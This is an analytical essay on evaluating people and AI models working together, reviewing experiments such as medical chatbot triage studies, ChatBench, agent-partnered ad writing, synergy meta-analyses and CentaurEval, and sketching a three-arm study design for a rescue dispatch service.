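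Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ran from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key.

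The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups could talk to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants did up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the key.

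When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who had a model, but its odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people with a model succeeded at this, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. Human gain on naming conditions was therefore negative. However, the control group could use the internet, and people with no help at all might have done worse than either group.

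The scoring may exaggerate the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to include one from the answer key, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The researchers also replaced 98 participants because a model had failed to respond in time, which is reasonable in a study of advice but excludes a failure that real patients would run into.

### Where the information got lost

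The researchers searched every conversation for the conditions that the model had mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant one in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, these rates were about 26 percentage points lower than when the models were given the full scenario, and people named a relevant condition in their final answers at a rate at least another 34 points lower. People apparently gave the models too little information, and then left relevant conditions that the models had mentioned out of their answers.

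The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see how this happened. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. One user given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Doctors ask questions because patients may not know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the one eventually accepted. A chatbot that doesn't take a history leaves patients to decide which facts to mention.

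Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. The model advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but sudden onset is a well-known warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so the missing detail may explain some of the difference.

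The models also made mistakes. In two conversations a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In another, a model gave someone in Britain a partial US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Users had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One user justified a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". The GPT-4o group was more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, even though their results were no better.

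This technically counts as emergent behaviour, since the low scores appeared only when people and models interacted, but most of it looks like an ordinary usability failure. People didn't know what to type, and they couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Bean and colleagues report that several users asked closed questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. Such questions tend to get narrow answers, which give users little reason to mention anything else. This comes closest to a pattern that users and models produced together, but 30 transcripts are too few to show how much it mattered.

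A standard protocol with real users would probably have revealed the problem quickly. If 16 in 30 first messages are incomplete, a tester who watches five ordinary users has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one incomplete message. It is harder to show that people do worse with a model than without it. If success rates are about 33% with the model and 47% without it, testers would need roughly 200 independent responses per group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would also need a control group, which a protocol that only checks the team against a requirement doesn't have.

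### What cheaper medical tests showed

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted the result. One was MedQA, a standard set of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on those questions with the score of the people who used it in the scenarios. The model's score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons, which covered ten scenarios, three models and two tasks.

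The benchmark scores largely didn't rise and fall with the human results. If they had, the benchmark could have been useful even if its scores were always too high. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because the benchmark had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain.

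The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge. It received a scenario and consulted each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, better than real people on both tasks.

The simulated patients also varied far less than real users. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten runs or in none. The researchers fitted a line to predict real users' scores from the simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point rise among simulated patients came with a ten-point rise among real users. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the course of action and indistinguishable from zero for naming conditions. The researchers tried only one patient prompt, adapted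 from earlier work, so these results are evidence against a common method of the time but not against every possible simulation.

They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, although a limited search could easily miss one. More recent work has mostly tested the AI systems alone. According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 partly to advise the public on how urgently to see a clinician. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) in which, for more than half of true emergencies, the product recommended a check-up within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department.

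That evaluation also found that in borderline cases the advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. So what patients choose to pass on still seems to affect the advice they get, even from a recent product. A structured test can't show how often real patients would pass on such remarks, or whether they would follow the advice.

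### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

Medical scenarios and exam questions differ in many ways, so a gap between results on the two could come from the material as well as from the user. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same 396 multiple-choice questions throughout. The questions came from MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, and covered mathematics at three levels, conceptual physics and moral judgement.

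In the main study, 650 paid participants each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. One group tried each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat, and the other went straight to the chatbot. Participants could see the full question while they chatted. The researchers wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind but no text to copy, so they disabled copying and pasting and required participants to write at least one message of their own. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer.

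To score the AI alone, the researchers gave each model every question 50 times. One version of the test used the usual benchmark format, which requires a single-letter reply. In the other, the model received only the question and answer options and could reply at length, and GPT-4o extracted its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the version that allowed longer replies, alongside the results for people who went straight to the chatbot.

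| Subject | Person alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

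In high school maths, people working with GPT-4o scored 29 points higher than people working alone (human gain), but 15 points lower than GPT-4o alone (synergy). The team did not reliably beat both of its members in any of the ten combinations of row and model. In physics, people with Llama scored five points higher than Llama alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank when people used the models. Averaged over subjects, the lead was 25 points when the models worked alone, nine among people who went straight to the chatbot, and five among those who tried the question themselves first. A buyer who looked only at the benchmark might pay for a large model when a small one would serve users nearly as well.

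People gained more from the chatbot in Chang and colleagues' study than in Bean and colleagues' medical study, probably because the studies were designed differently. Chang and colleagues gave participants a complete question with the possible answers listed, while participants in the medical study had to decide which parts of a story mattered. The comparison group in Chang and colleagues' study had no outside help, while the one in the medical study had the internet. There is therefore no general answer to whether people do better with a language model, even for models of the same year.

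Some of the apparent gap between the AI and the team came from the way the researchers tested the AI. The AI's score when it answered with a single letter differed from the team's score by an average of 21 points, and its score when it replied freely differed by an average of ten. The more natural test of the model alone therefore removed about half of the error with little extra work. The ban on copying probably widened the remaining gap, because people who can paste the whole question give the model nearly the same input as the benchmark does.

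For individual questions, even the better test had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the team's accuracy. Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if interaction made no difference. Combining the person's and the AI's separate scores raised the correlation only to 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether people tried the question first. This is direct evidence that a team's score can't be calculated from its members' scores.

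### What users changed

Chang and colleagues found that only 34% of the conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user restating the question almost word for word and then submitting the model's answer. They used GPT-4o to classify the conversations, so their counts contain some machine error.

In over 300 conversations, the team got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%, so most of the failures were not caused by users ignoring good advice. Users had often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number that a maths problem needed.

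Users also influenced the model's answers. In some conversations, the team correctly answered a question that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the model produced the right answer after the user's prompting. In about 10%, it moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one as the conversation went on. Some of the team's successes must be lucky guesses, since each question had only four options, but luck doesn't explain a model correcting itself in response to a user.

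These recoveries fit the definition of emergent behaviour better than the failures, because neither team member could reliably reach the answer alone. The failures mostly come from incomplete instructions, which is a familiar problem. A standard protocol with real users would capture both in the average score, but evaluators would need the conversation logs and the AI's own score on every question to tell them apart.

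People who tried a question before opening the chat corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the chatbot's help, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. A final score alone would combine these effects. Reporting them separately would be more useful to a service for which new errors matter more than missed improvements.

### ChatBench's simulator

Chang and colleagues also built a simulated user by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the real conversations in their data about 237 of the questions. They tested it on the other 159. Given a question, the simulator writes an opening message. After each reply, it either continues the conversation or submits an answer.

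Before fine-tuning, the simulator rarely made the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well they would do. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between its accuracy on each question and that of real users from 0.41 to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for conversations with Llama.

The free-reply test of the AI alone is a fairer point of comparison than the untrained simulator, and its correlations were 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama. With either model, a tester would have done better with no simulated user than with the untrained one. Fine-tuning produced a clear improvement for GPT-4o but added only 0.04 for Llama, although it reduced the average size of the error for both. The held-out questions came from the same five subjects and involved the same two models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simulator would work for a new task or model.

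### An early warning from an image game

Researchers found a similar mismatch before chatbots were widely used. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, built a game called GuessWhich, in which an AI called Alice sees a secret picture and a person has to find it in a set of similar pictures. After Alice answers nine of the person's questions, the person clicks on pictures until they find the right one, and teams that need fewer clicks do better.

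One version of Alice had learned to imitate people's answers to questions about pictures, and the other was trained further by playing a similar game with a questioning bot. In earlier work by Das and colleagues, the pair of bots found the right picture more often after this extra training. The advantage disappeared with human partners, who needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the simpler Alice and 7.19 with the further-trained one, a difference well within chance (p = 0.44). They also rated the two versions about equally for accuracy, fluency and four other qualities.

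Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own figures suggest that when bots played both roles, most of the improvement came from the questioner, the part that a person took over in the game with people. With the simpler questioning bot, the two versions of Alice needed 5.6 and 5.3 guesses, and with the further-trained one both needed 4.7. This is a more specific conclusion than the usual one that a better AI need not make a better team.

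These results reflect a substitute test that measured the wrong thing, not emergent behaviour, and an ordinary trial with real users exposed the problem. The trial was fairly small, however. Its 560 games came from 28 sessions of ten games with each version, and games by the same person resemble one another, so it could have missed a real difference of half a guess.

### People paired with an AI agent

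The experiments so far involved an AI that answered when someone wrote to it. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied an AI that could act on shared work without waiting for a request. They built an online workspace where two partners could chat, edit an advertisement, choose pictures and generate new ones. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 people in the US to work with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to act or wait. The agent could do everything its human partner could except submit a finished advertisement.

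Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was human. The pairs produced 11,024 advertisements, which 1,168 other people rated.

People with an AI partner submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people in human pairs. A human pair has two workers, so a mixed pair submitted about three quarters as many as a human pair. The rules may explain part of the per-person difference, because both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show human gain. It also can't show synergy, because it has no score for the agent alone.

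On a seven-point scale, raters scored the mixed pairs' text 0.32 higher and their pictures 0.14 lower. To see whether these differences mattered, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in early 2025, where users saw them 4.9 million times. They found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of pair in clicks, cost per click or reading time.

Ju and Aral argue that the overall result hides a real gain, because better text was associated with more clicks. They estimate that the mixed pairs' better text raised the click rate by about 1%, or roughly 15 extra clicks per million views at the average rate of 0.14%. Their general point that an average can hide offsetting strengths and weaknesses is more persuasive than their claim about this particular gain.

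The way people worked changed much more than the results did. Participants with an AI partner:

- sent 56% more messages
- wrote a larger share of messages about the task and a smaller share about feelings or rapport
- made 73% fewer direct edits to the text
- left 58% of the text work to their partner, compared with 50% in human pairs, where the average has to be 50%.

A test that scored only the finished advertisements or their clicks would have recorded none of this. Team researchers' existing communication measures would have detected the increase in messages, but only a detailed log of edits shows how the work was divided. Even then, some edits may be misattributed, because Ju and Aral identified the agent's writing by sudden jumps of more than ten characters, which also occur when a person pastes text.

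Within the sessions, the agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points around the moments when people praised its work. Praise had no significant effect of this kind in human pairs. People seem to have discovered what the agent did well and handed over more of it. This is the best candidate for emergent behaviour, because nobody had told people to do it and neither partner could have shown it alone. The habit was mostly harmless in this task, but in a control room it could lead a dispatcher to hand over more after a run of easy calls, just before a hard one.

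Ju and Aral also link ways of working to better or worse results, but their wording is stronger than their evidence. They write in the summary that task-focused communication "produced" higher productivity in mixed pairs. However, they didn't assign people to communicate in particular ways, and they later acknowledge that these analyses are correlational. The estimated association with output in mixed pairs is also small. Going from no task-focused messages to only task-focused messages would be associated with about half an advertisement more per person in mixed pairs, compared with about four fewer in human pairs. The data do support the claim that a communication style associated with poor output between people need not be a bad sign with an AI. Testers who score mixed teams using criteria for human teamwork could therefore underrate good teams.

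Ju and Aral go further in the title of a companion paper, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), where they claim that the match between partners' personalities affects how well they collaborate. If they are right, testing either partner alone could not measure this effect.

The experiment tried to hide whether each partner was a human or an AI, but this worked poorly. Among people with an AI partner, 94.5% recognised it as an AI. Only 57.4% of those with a human partner were confident that it was human, and the rest suspected an AI or were undecided. The experiment may therefore understate how differently people treat a partner they know to be human.

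### Sameness across teams

Ju and Aral also found that the mixed pairs' advertisements were more alike. They used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar numbers, and measured each advertisement's distance from its group's average. The distance was clearly smaller for mixed pairs, and smaller still for people who left more of the writing to the agent.

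Testers have to compare teams to detect this similarity, since each team's advertisement may be perfectly good on its own. It is doubtful, however, that the similarity emerged from the teamwork. All the mixed pairs worked with the same version of one model, and a thousand advertisements written by that model alone might be just as alike. Ju and Aral don't report such a test, which would have been easy to run and would have shown how much variety the human partners added.

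### Larger groups

All four experiments paired one person with one AI system, so they don't show how a language model affects a discussion among several people. Some habits, such as the dispatchers' trimming notes and leaving them unread, can't develop in a pair. Ju and Aral point out that their workspace could also hold teams with several people or several agents, which would let researchers study such patterns.

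Results from older AI systems may not apply to teams that use language models. In McNeese and colleagues' older study, participants became less proactive alongside an AI teammate, while in Ju and Aral's, participants wrote more to an agent than to a human partner. The tasks, roles and technology all differed, so the contrast doesn't show that language models have reversed the earlier pattern. But it does make it risky to use either study to predict how much several dispatchers in a control room would talk.

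## How should a controlled study of the whole team be designed?

Ju and Aral's advertising experiment could not measure human gain or synergy. A study that measures both needs to compare three conditions on the same tasks: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

Suppose the rescue service writes 100 new simulated incidents, harder than the earlier ones, and again counts the searches that succeed within two hours. The dispatchers succeed in 60 without the model. The model's unedited plans succeed in 70, and the dispatchers and model together succeed in 69. Human gain is 69 − 60 = +9, and synergy is 69 − 70 = −1.

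No crew can work the same incident twice, because they would remember where the hiker was, so the testers split the incidents into two sets of 50. Half the crews, chosen at random, work set A alone and set B with the model, and the other half do the reverse. The testers also randomise which condition comes first, since dispatchers who have just worked with the model may copy its way of planning when they next work alone. Crews working alone should have the map and stock search patterns they would use if there were no model.

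The standard error of a success rate p from n independent results is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the team it is √(0.69 × 0.31/100), or about 4.6 points. The model's score is about as uncertain, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for synergy therefore runs from about −14 to +12, and the testers can't tell a synergy of −1 from zero. They also can't be sure that the human gain is above zero, because its interval runs from about −4 to +22.

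A study would need about 440 results per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of nine points, and about 33,000 per arm to detect a synergy of −1. Comparing the arms incident by incident reduces these numbers by cancelling out differences in difficulty, but detecting one point would usually still take thousands. It makes more sense to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter. A service that insists on a human decision might accept a team up to five points worse than the model, and the testers would then check whether the interval rules out a loss of more than five points.

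The AI-alone arm should include several model samples per incident, because a single draft may succeed by luck. How much this helps depends on whether results vary more between drafts for the same incident or between incidents. If the model has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 incidents, ten drafts per incident reduce the standard error of its score from 4.6 points to 1.4. If it always succeeds on 70 incidents and always fails on the other 30, extra drafts don't reduce the standard error, and the testers need more incidents.

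Measured synergy has another bias. If the dispatchers and the model both had true scores of 70, chance would usually put one of them ahead. The higher of the two measured scores would average about 72.6, so a team whose true score was also 70 would appear to have a synergy of −2.6. Collecting more results per arm reduces this bias.

### When to fix the AI's output

Testers can show crews prepared drafts or let the model write them live. They should use prepared drafts to test whether dispatchers notice a wrong trail name, so that every crew meets the same error and a rare error turns up often enough to count. If they want to know how well the team performs or what habits it develops, they have to let the model write live so that its output varies. This fits the advice in the BMW researchers' laboratory guidelines to match the prototype to the aim of the study. In both cases, the testers should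 keep the model version, settings and prompt unchanged until the study ends.

As a middle course, the testers could have the model write five drafts for each of 20 incidents and give each draft to four crews, for 400 runs. If all four crews given one draft fail while the crews given the other drafts succeed, the draft is the likely cause. With only one draft per incident, the testers couldn't distinguish a hard incident from a bad draft. The model could respond live after the first draft, but the runs would then start to diverge.

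If a study plants errors in a third of its fixed drafts, dispatchers will probably become suspicious and catch more errors than they would on an ordinary shift.

### What the pooled experiments show

Most single studies are too small to settle the question, so it helps to use meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many experiments. They usually report Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). If the standard deviation were ten points, a g of −0.23 would mean that teams scored an average of 2.3 points lower than the comparison group.

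*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that was not generative. On average, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Measured against the better of the two, teams gained when the person was the stronger member and lost when the AI was.

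*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) says the same review found "positive synergy" in creating content. But it quotes a weaker claim, that gains were significantly greater there than in decision tasks. If decision tasks showed a loss, the gain in creating content could be significantly greater without being reliably above zero.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated their earlier review. *AutoAnalysis* uses AI agents to find papers, screen them and extract the numbers, and it covers only generative AI. The October 2026 run included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than the better member alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

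The second estimate is based on far less evidence. Of 451 experiments that compared teams with people alone, only 54 also measured the AI alone. The rest, about seven in eight, can't show whether the AI would have done better without the person. Running the model by itself is usually the cheapest arm of a study, so cost is a poor reason to leave it out.

The results also varied widely between experiments, and excluding eight outliers reduced the loss to −0.20. The bias from picking the higher of two noisy scores probably explains little of the loss, since it would be about 0.08 with 50 results per arm and equally good members. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that disappointing small studies went unpublished. The review leaves out preprints. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI auditor found no wrong means, standard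 deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30.

The two reviews do not establish that teams are getting worse, because their intervals overlap and synergy can fall while a team improves. For example, if a better model scored 80 alone and raised the dispatchers' joint score from 69 to 75, human gain would rise from 9 to 15 but synergy would fall from −1 to −5.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, by both measures, where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They tested each study feature separately and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the finding still needs an experimental test. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 review's studies and found tentative evidence, also worth testing, that synergy was higher where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Dispatchers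 on real shifts usually hear whether a crew found the hiker, so a study that withholds this feedback could underestimate what they would achieve after a few weeks.

### Skill alone and skill with an AI

A team average also hides differences between people. Two dispatchers might each succeed on 60% of incidents alone, but with the model, one might succeed on 75% and the other on 63%. Their average with the model is 69%, although one gained 15 points and the other gained three.

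Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate the two skills with item response theory, a method best known from exams, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form, for person i and task j:

log-odds of success alone = aᵢ − dⱼ

log-odds of success with the AI = cᵢ − dⱼ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here, a is the person's skill alone, c is their skill with the AI, and d is the difficulty of the task. Because both lines include d, happening to get easy tasks with the AI doesn't make a person appear good at using it.

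Riedl and Weidmann applied the method to data from 667 people who solved reasoning tasks with and without a model. The gain was 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama-3.1-8B. They call these gains synergy, but the comparison is with people alone, so what they measured is human gain. When Chang and colleagues tested the same two models, people with GPT-4o usually scored below GPT-4o alone.

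Solving problems alone and solving them with the AI were distinct skills. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the AI, but not alone. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that training dispatchers to take another's perspective would help. Weaker solvers gained the most, which is expected when gains are measured in percentage points, since someone who already succeeds on 90% of tasks can gain at most ten points.

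The rescue service's best dispatchers may therefore not be its best users of the model. To find out, testers need each person to do a fair number of tasks in both conditions. A dispatcher's score of 60% on ten incidents has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The statistical model improves such rough estimates by drawing on everyone's results, but three incidents are still too few to judge one person reliably.

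### Who proposes and who approves

The same people and model can also work together in different ways. The model might propose one plan for a dispatcher to approve, propose three for her to choose from, or check for mistakes while she plans. All three arrangements satisfy a rule that a human must make the final decision.

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that testers should vary how work is divided between humans and AI. They simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the roads ahead. A human or an AI judged whether each road was clear, and a human or an AI chose the route. The AI was faster, but its accuracy varied more with the terrain. Some arrangements performed outside the range between human-only and AI-only, so testing only those two would not have shown the full range of results. Enlarging the map while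 keeping the same density of mines also changed how some arrangements compared with others.

The "humans" were simulated and followed rules, such as demanding more confidence from the AI after hitting a mine. The presentation mentions no generative model. All the effects were statistically significant, but that is easy to achieve when designers can run a simulation as often as they like. The work shows that the arrangement can matter a great deal and offers an inexpensive way to decide which arrangements to try with real crews, but it can't predict which will suit dispatchers.

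### Benchmarks with people in them

Several researchers want to make such comparisons a routine part of AI evaluation. In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. They argue that these would measure qualities such as helpfulness directly and encourage developers to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which is developing the idea, adds that exam-style benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once all of them score highly.

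In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of evaluation. Developers would screen every model with standalone benchmarks and refine the collaboration with substitutes for people, such as simulated users. They would keep studies with real participants for systems close to deployment or for setting a baseline in a new field. The paper groups the measures under three headings, and the last column of the table adds examples from the control room.

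| Group | Measures proposed | For the dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Team task performance | Quality, time and resources, stability across conditions, novelty | Searches that succeed within two hours, by day and by night |
| Human-centred outcomes | Experience, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance, sense of control | Success without the model before and after the study |
| Collaborative fluency | Communication overhead, shared understanding, responsiveness, recovery from mistakes | How long a wrong location stays in the plan |

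They also propose a first study, which nobody seems to have run yet. Programmers would fix real problems from public software projects in one of four conditions: human alone, AI alone, both working at the same time, or both taking turns. Before and after the sessions with the AI, participants would solve other problems unaided, to show whether their own skills had improved or declined. Most three-arm studies lack these unaided tests, which a rescue service needs because the model will be offline at some point.

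The claim that benchmarks push developers towards replacing people is harder to test, but a buyer can use this study design without accepting that claim.

### Tasks built to need both partners

In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of coding tasks meant to be too hard for either people or AI working alone. They took ordinary programming problems and added vague requirements, diagrams, undocumented old code and business rules to make them hard for the models, and tedious work and unfamiliar tools to slow down people working alone. They kept a template only if a baseline model solved at most one of 20 tasks made from it and every other leading model they tried solved at most one of ten.

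Forty-five computer science students and recent graduates, all regular users of coding agents, each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The model also attempted 450 tasks by itself. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Difficulty | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7 | 1.3 | 43.3 |
| Medium | 13.3 | 0.7 | 26.7 |
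| Hard | 6.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| All | 18.9 | 0.7 | 31.1 |

Human gain was 12.2 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (paired test, p = 0.007). Synergy was also 12.2 points, because people alone outperformed the AI alone. The teams' performance fell from 43% to 23% across difficulty levels, although Luo and colleagues describe it as stable. The comparison at the hard level is also based on only 30 attempts per condition, with seven successes against two.

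The AI scored near zero mostly because the researchers kept only tasks the models couldn't do. That selection made the person almost certain to be the stronger member of the team, which is the situation where the 2024 meta-analysis also found gains. The experiment shows that such tasks exist and that people with an agent solve more of them, but not how common they are in a programmer's week.

More computing alone does not explain the teams' advantage over the AI. Teams used over four times as many tokens per task as the AI did alone, but when Luo and colleagues gave the AI ten attempts at each task, it still solved only 3.1%. Having a researcher rescue it from purely procedural failures, such as a stalled tool, raised this to 4.2%.

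Such tasks may not stay hard. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, and scores were already rising among them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 8.7% of the individual checks within tasks on its first attempt, and its successor, Sonnet 4, passed 19.2%. By October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues were using GPT-6 Astra to run their review and Claude Fable 5.1 to audit it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for collaboration depends on the model, and propose using the benchmark to track how that need changes.

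That works only if they keep the same tasks and rerun all three arms. If they replace each task that a new model solves with one it can't, the AI-alone score will stay near zero and people will always appear to be needed. Results from the human arms can also become outdated as programmers learn to use better agents. A rescue service would do better to draw incidents at random from its records, including those the model handles easily.

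In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 322 fairly simple jobs that clients had paid for on the freelance site Upwork, and had experts mark the results against a checklist. When an agent failed, it tried again with the experts' comments. Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate rose from 39.8% to 51.2% and GPT-5's from 19.6% to 33.5%.

These jobs are closer to ordinary demand, but the comparison isn't a three-arm study. It lacks measured results from freelancers working alone, so synergy can't be calculated. It also mixes the value of expert advice with the value of a second try. An extra condition with a retry but no comments would separate the two. The comments also addressed the checklist items used to mark the second attempt.

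### What to log besides the score

Two crews can both score 69 after working in very different ways, so the testers need a record of how each crew worked. Ju and Aral built their platform, Pairit, because off-the-shelf tools for experiments didn't record messages, edits and calls to outside software together. In a control room, the record would also need to include phone and radio traffic.

To measure communication, the testers should track particular facts as well as count messages. They could put five important facts into each caller's script, such as the hiker's bad knee, and check whether each one reaches the notes, the plan and the crew. If 90% of the facts reach the notes in the first week and 50% in the sixth, the dispatchers have probably started leaving facts out. The British study of medical chatbots used much the same method to find where information was lost.

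A handover passes responsibility for a piece of work from one member to another. The log should record who had the task, who took it over, what information went with it and how long the receiver took to act. Gaps in who had the task may reveal the most. For example, if the model marks a search area "for review" and each dispatcher thinks the other is reviewing it, nobody has the task, although every member has done what it was supposed to do. A test of the final score would catch this only when the hiker was in that area.

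Recovery from error has at least three parts: how long a mistake lasts, who notices it, and whether the correction holds. A dispatcher may correct a trail name at 14:05 and find the old name back in the model's next draft at 14:20. If she fixes it again, the search succeeds and the score doesn't reflect the repeated error. These repeated corrections arise from the interaction between dispatcher and model, and they take up attention she may need when five calls are open.

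The more measures a study uses, the more likely it is that one will look unusual by chance. Twenty independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testers can reduce this risk by naming a few measures in advance and dividing the sessions. They might watch the first ten freely, write down any apparent pattern, and then test for it in the next twenty. This makes them less likely to mistake a coincidence for a habit, though it doesn't make a rare pattern more likely to appear.

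### Cost, speed and real work

The obvious objection is that such a study would take too much of people's time. Getting 440 results in each of the two arms with people, at ten incidents a session, would take 88 sessions. With two dispatchers working three hours per session, that is 528 hours of their time, and more if results from the same crew resemble one another. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms, recruit participants online and start with small, simple tasks. They point to the clinical-trial industry, which recruits participants quickly, and to LMArena, a public ranking of models based on people's votes.

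Shared platforms would help, since much of the expense of a first study is in building scenarios and logging software. The LMArena example is weaker, because its votes measure which answer people prefer, not whether they do a task better with it. Online recruitment is also a problem, because in the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. A cheap study that recruits crowdworkers could therefore underrate a model that would help trained dispatchers.

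Studies with people also take months, while developers change their models every few weeks. Kulveit and colleagues propose the three tiers to address this, which is sensible as long as the cheaper tiers rank systems in roughly the right order. They may not, since GPT-4o's large lead over Llama mostly disappeared once Chang and colleagues added people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated people can't replace real ones, and want to use the simulations mainly for screening. A buyer could also keep 20 incidents for a short rerun after each update, which would detect a collapse in performance but not a five-point decline.

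The reply on transfer to real work is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues say that full validity requires real participants, but laboratory studies have real participants too. Luo and colleagues used the tools that programmers use every day, and their participants rated the tasks as realistic. That removes one source of doubt, but an hour-long task with hidden checks still isn't equivalent to months on a project with colleagues, and most of those raters were students or had been until recently. Yi and colleagues used paid jobs but concede that passing their checklist isn't the same as satisfying a client.

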